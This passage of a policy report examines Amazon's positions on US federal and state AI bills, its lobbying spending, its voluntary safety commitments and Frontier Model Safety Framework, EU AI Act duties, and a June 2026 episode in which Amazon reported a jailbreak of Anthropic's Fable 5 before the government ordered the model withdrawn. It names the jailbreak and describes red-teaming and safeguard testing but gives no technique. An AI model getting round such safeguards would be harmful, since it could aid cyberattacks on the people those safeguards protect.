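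A draft of the Great American AI Act followed in June 2026. Amazon does not appear to have publicly supported or opposed this draft either, and an association's general support for preemption would not show what Amazon thought of the draft's specific terms.

Democrats have since won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. On the day the framework came out, a group of Democrats had announced a bill to repeal the December order. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who helps lead the AI caucus, complained that the White House wanted to kill state laws "without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails". That objection leaves room for a deal in which Congress overrides some state laws but also puts real duties on AI companies. Such a bill would normally need sixty votes in the Senate, and Trump could still veto it.

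If Congress offered one national law with outside testing and fines, Amazon would be in the awkward position of deciding whether having a single law was worth accepting those terms.

### A binding rule for someone else

Amazon reportedly supported one federal bill that would impose new duties on the AI industry, the GAIN AI Act. The bill, which senators proposed in 2025, would have made companies that sell advanced AI chips offer them to American buyers before exporting them to countries such as China. According to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*, a chipmaker seeking an export licence would have to certify that it had dealt with US demand.

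Microsoft and Anthropic openly supported the bill. Officials in Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Ammon News summarized in *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The claim about the moratorium also came from unnamed sources, but this one is more specific because it includes which part of Amazon spoke, to whom and on which side.

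If the report is right, Amazon doesn't oppose all binding rules, though it is less clear that we can infer much from this about AI safety. The duty would have fallen on Nvidia and other chipmakers, and cloud companies would have gotten earlier access to scarce chips. Nvidia warned that the bill would distort the market, and Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that it could damage the American lead it was supposed to protect. There is also a security argument for the bill, because chips that stay in America cannot train a rival's models. Amazon could believe that argument and also like the bill for commercial reasons.

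The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence bill, but the House did not, and Congress left it out of the final law. Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists export controls and the defence bill but does not name the GAIN AI Act. House Republicans had also wanted the defence bill to include their ban on state AI laws. An entry for the defence bill could therefore refer to chips, state AI laws or ordinary military cloud contracts, and only the contracts would be routine business for AWS.

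### Four state bills

The states have given Amazon more detailed proposals to react to. The broadest was California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. It would also have required large computing providers to check any customer buying enough capacity to train such a model. That duty would have applied to AWS whether or not Amazon built a frontier model of its own. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, but Amazon itself has no known public position on it.

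A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It dropped SB 1047's audits and checks on cloud customers. Chamber of Progress opposed this bill too, although Anthropic supported it. Amazon again does not seem to have taken a public position of its own. SB 53 would require much less of Amazon than SB 1047 would have, and perhaps little that Amazon had not already promised voluntarily.

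New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with a 72-hour deadline for the reports. Amazon has no known position on it. Chamber of Progress's general argument against state AI laws would cover the RAISE Act, but that is weaker evidence than a letter about a particular bill.

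The Colorado AI Act is the most revealing of the four. As the legislature passed it in 2024, the law requires developers and business users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, though legislators later delayed it. These requirements are quite close to the risk-based regulation that David Zapolsky was recommending in 2024. Amazon could have recommended the law to Congress as a model while objecting that a state had written it, but there is no sign that Amazon did. One possible reason is that the law puts duties on the developer as well as on the bank or employer using the software.

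Amazon may have tried to influence these bills without taking public positions. Companies can give legislators detailed wording in private, as Amazon's lobbyists did with Washington state's biometrics bill, and leave the press statements to an association.

### What Amazon spends on lobbying

Amazon's quarterly spending on federal lobbying in 2025 adds up to about $17.7 million. The company spent $4.33 million in the first quarter, according to Legis1's *Amazon Corporate LLC Shells Out $4.33 Million* (2025), and $4.46 million and $4.35 million in the next two, according to filings cited by Quiver Quantitative (2025). Amazon's own report lists $4.59 million for the last quarter.

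The best available figure for 2024 is slightly higher, at $17.89 million, but it comes from PowerMap (2026), a little-known research site, and deserves some caution. The decline itself is more certain, since *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) also reports that Amazon spent slightly less in 2025 than in 2024. Amazon evidently did not need a larger budget for the moratorium fight.

Amazon spent $4.38 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026). Meta spent $7.1 million and Google $2.9 million in the same period. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). At its first-quarter pace, Amazon would have spent about $13 million by the end of September. It spent at most $5.9 million in the third quarter, because that was Meta's total and the highest of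 any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

The AI labs are catching up. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

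Amazon's totals cover everything it lobbies on, including postal rates, drones, food benefits, music licensing and the minimum wage. The filings do not divide the money by subject. The AI bill that Amazon names most consistently is the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers and small businesses access to computing power. The first-quarter 2026 filing lists it again, along with AI safety in general. That filing lists no bill to override state AI laws, even though the White House published its framework that quarter.

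## Who decides that a model is safe: voluntary commitments, the EU AI Act and a government order

No US federal law defines when a model is safe enough to release, so Amazon decides this itself for its Nova models. In Europe a regulator can now check such decisions and, if necessary, reverse them. In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic within days of a launch, after a warning from Amazon.

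### What Amazon promised

In July 2023 Amazon and six other companies made eight commitments to the White House. They agreed to have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming. They also agreed to share what they learned with governments and each other, including any attempts they knew of to get around safeguards. They promised to guard their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what the models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

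These promises covered only models stronger than GPT-4 and the other leading systems at the time, so they did not apply to Amazon's 2023 Titan models. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice president of public policy, later said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

Amazon joined a narrower but more demanding agreement at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to decide in advance what level of severe risk it would not tolerate and to publish a framework for staying below that level. If a company couldn't keep a model below it, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

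### From a threshold to a release

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, fulfilling the Seoul promise to publish one. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) still cited the same version that November, and the company does not appear to have replaced it since. The framework covers three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

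For cyberattacks, a model reaches the critical threshold if it would let someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking find new, valuable weaknesses in software and automate attacks on them. The model has to provide "material uplift", meaning substantially more help than the person could get from public research or existing tools.

Amazon first tries to find the limits of what a model can do. It runs automated tests, hires experts to attack the model, and may compare how well people perform a task with and without it. If the model reaches the threshold, Amazon adds safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers and tighter control over the weights. It then tests the safeguards, and promises not to release the model until they can reliably keep the dangerous ability from malicious users.

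If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team must report it to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and "legal counsel". Senior leaders then make the "go/no-go decision". The framework does not name David Zapolsky, but he runs the legal department, so the report would probably go to him or someone who works for him. Outsiders have a smaller role. METR, a research group, tested Nova Premier's ability to automate AI research, and a firm called Nemesys Insights assessed the model's weapons risks. Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release.

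Because uplift is defined relative to what the public already has, a Nova model that is good at hacking might not cross the threshold if a rival has already released an equally good one. This is reasonable for one company, since holding back Nova would protect nobody. But if every developer reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

The framework is also weaker than the Seoul agreement in one respect. Amazon promises not to deploy a dangerous model but makes no promise about developing one, and its September 2026 statement on safety doesn't either. Amazon also doesn't promise to withdraw a model if someone defeats the safeguards after release, only to respond quickly to such incidents.

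### How outsiders scored Amazon

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and checked them against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

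Amazon met 20 of the 30 criteria, or 67%. It tied with Meta, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and scored above the average for the 16 companies, which was 53% in the published version. Amazon was one of only five companies to get any credit for protecting model weights. It got none for sharing non-public information with the government or for red-teaming that covered every danger on the White House's list, points that only OpenAI and Anthropic earned.

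A missing point does not prove that a company broke a promise because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the companies never agreed to publish what they did, apart from the commitment on public reporting. Amazon might also score higher today. By the end of 2024, only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for catching insider threats, and Amazon described its own in the framework a few weeks later.

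*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much companies disclose about their models. Amazon filled in a report on Nova Premier covering 100 indicators, two researchers scored each answer, and the company could contest the results. Amazon scored 39 out of 100, slightly below the mean of 41 for 13 companies. It had scored 12 in 2023, but the researchers have since replaced most of the questions and made several stricter, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

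Amazon got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. It was also not among the four companies that published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. That is a more serious gap, because Amazon promises in its framework to publish information about these tests when it launches a frontier model. It did publish a detailed evaluation of Nova Premier later, so part of the problem may have been timing.

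The index awards points for disclosure rather than good conduct. Amazon earned a point for the answer "We do not coordinate evaluations with any government entities or AI Safety Institutes", which appears in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*. It had joined the US safety institute's consortium and pledged $5 million in computing credits, but the consortium does not evaluate commercial products, as Amazon noted when it joined. Amazon lost a point because its list of promises to governments left out the White House commitments, even though its policy staff called them a foundation.

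### What the EU can require

The EU AI Act also leaves the first decision to the company, but it adds duties and a regulator. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe must document it, explain its abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the law describes as having "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents.

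The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Amazon does not disclose how much computing it used to train Nova Premier, so outsiders can't tell from its publications whether the stricter duties for such models apply. Amazon would have to notify the European Commission if the model exceeded the threshold.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026 and can do so for older ones from August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nova 2 Lite, released in December 2025, is already subject to enforcement, while Nova Premier has until 2027. The Commission can test a model itself, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and order it to restrict or recall the model, while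 no outside evaluator of Nova has comparable powers.

AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an assessment by a research lab in Dublin, offers some evidence of how well Amazon has complied. It graded Amazon's public summary of that model's training data C+ for both transparency and usefulness. The summary mostly followed the official template, but it did not list the large public datasets Amazon had used, and its descriptions were too general. Amazon had last updated it on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, though it could have been a routine update. Only the Commission, not a research lab, can decide whether the summary meets the legal requirements.

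Amazon signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, a guide to meeting the duties for general-purpose models. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the company was among the first 26 signatories, on 1 August 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The European Commission lists no such restriction for Amazon, so the company seems to have accepted all three chapters.

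Signing should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises for companies, because the European Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. Under the safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk are expected to write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. Amazon already had a framework, so signing probably took less work than it would have for a company starting from nothing. But because Amazon signed, a regulator can now ask whether it followed its framework.

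### High-risk uses and the delay

The Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The company that provides the system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data and make sure that people can oversee it. An employer that uses such a system must assign competent staff to supervise it and tell its workers about it. Amazon could have duties both as a seller of such software and as a large employer in Europe. But if a bank built its own loan software on Nova, the bank would carry most of the high-risk duties. This is close to what Amazon has recommended in the United States, which is to regulate how AI is used.

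The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. It is unclear what Amazon asked for while legislators were writing the Act, or whether it supported the delay.

The best guide to Amazon's thinking is ITPro's *Responsibility and innovation are not opposites*, a December 2025 interview with Sasha Rubel, who leads AI policy at AWS. Speaking shortly after the Commission had proposed the amendment, she called for simpler rules that match those of other countries. She compared overregulation of AI to the British law that once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every car. She also cited a survey for AWS in which 68% of organizations in the EU did not understand their duties under the Act. Companies unsure about compliance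 invested up to 30% less in technology.

AWS paid for the survey and sells AI technology, so it has an interest in the result. Companies that invest little may also have had less reason to study the law, in which case the confusion did not cause the low investment. Still, it is a problem if two-thirds of organizations don't understand a law. Rubel's argument supports clearer rules more than a delay, since a company confused by the Act in 2026 could be just as confused in 2027.

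### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Andy Jassy mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives this account, relying on two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. The sources said Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models.

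Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* makes the approach sound more deliberate. In its version, Amazon called officials on the Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning.

On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening the Commerce Department imposed an export control that required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no good way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign. By about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone. The government lifted the control on 30 June.

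An Amazon spokesperson said that, for a large cloud provider, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that the company does not share the details. That statement is consistent with the official request that Jassy speak to Bessent, but in both accounts Amazon raised the subject first.

Anthropic replied that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be a reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the jailbreak was relatively simple and that people could get the same results from other models. If other models could produce the same results, that would have been a good defence under Amazon's framework, which counts only the help a model gives beyond what is already available.

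Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the model had given the kind of help that defenders of computer systems need. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but her point is still serious, because defenders and attackers both need to find weaknesses in software. A safeguard that blocked every request to find them would make the model useless for defence.

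Officials argued that Mythos was more dangerous than other companies' models, and that the government needed time to strengthen its own defences before anyone released a model of that level. On this view, even a narrow gap in the safeguards could matter a great deal. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said none of this would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic's side says the government never explained the threat, but Anthropic had already learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, so it had at least some idea of the problem.

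The officials have a stronger case for acting than for using an export control. The order restricted access by nationality, so in principle an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British engineer at Anthropic could not. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called the order "not well thought-out" for much the same reason, in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought it stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed export-control powers for software used over the internet.

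The order showed that a government can act on a danger within a day, which the EU's procedures would probably not allow. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no independent body to hear its side first. One person speaking to Axios called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

### Why Amazon spoke up

None of these accounts mentions Zapolsky or Brian Huseman. Zapolsky is in charge of government relations, so he may well have known about the calls, but there is no evidence that either man advised Jassy or spoke to officials.

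The simplest explanation of Amazon's motive is that it was worried about security. AWS protects a huge number of customers who would suffer from better cyberattacks, and Amazon had early access to Mythos so that it could fix its own software. In 2023, Amazon had also promised the White House that it would tell both developers and the government what it knew about attempts to defeat safeguards. But Moussouris did not think the findings were alarming, and Amazon had already told Anthropic about them.

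A ban threatened Amazon's Bedrock sales and its stake in Anthropic, which weakens any suspicion that Amazon wanted to hold back a competitor while Nova caught up. Jassy reportedly spoke about every lab's models, which suggests he was not singling out Anthropic, but that account comes from sources close to Amazon.

Jassy may also have wanted to be useful to an administration whose goodwill Amazon needs, without expecting anything so drastic. Herrera and Nolan write that he almost certainly knew officials were already at odds with Anthropic. They also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, Amazon's warning may have given officials a reason to do what some of them already wanted, whatever Jassy intended.
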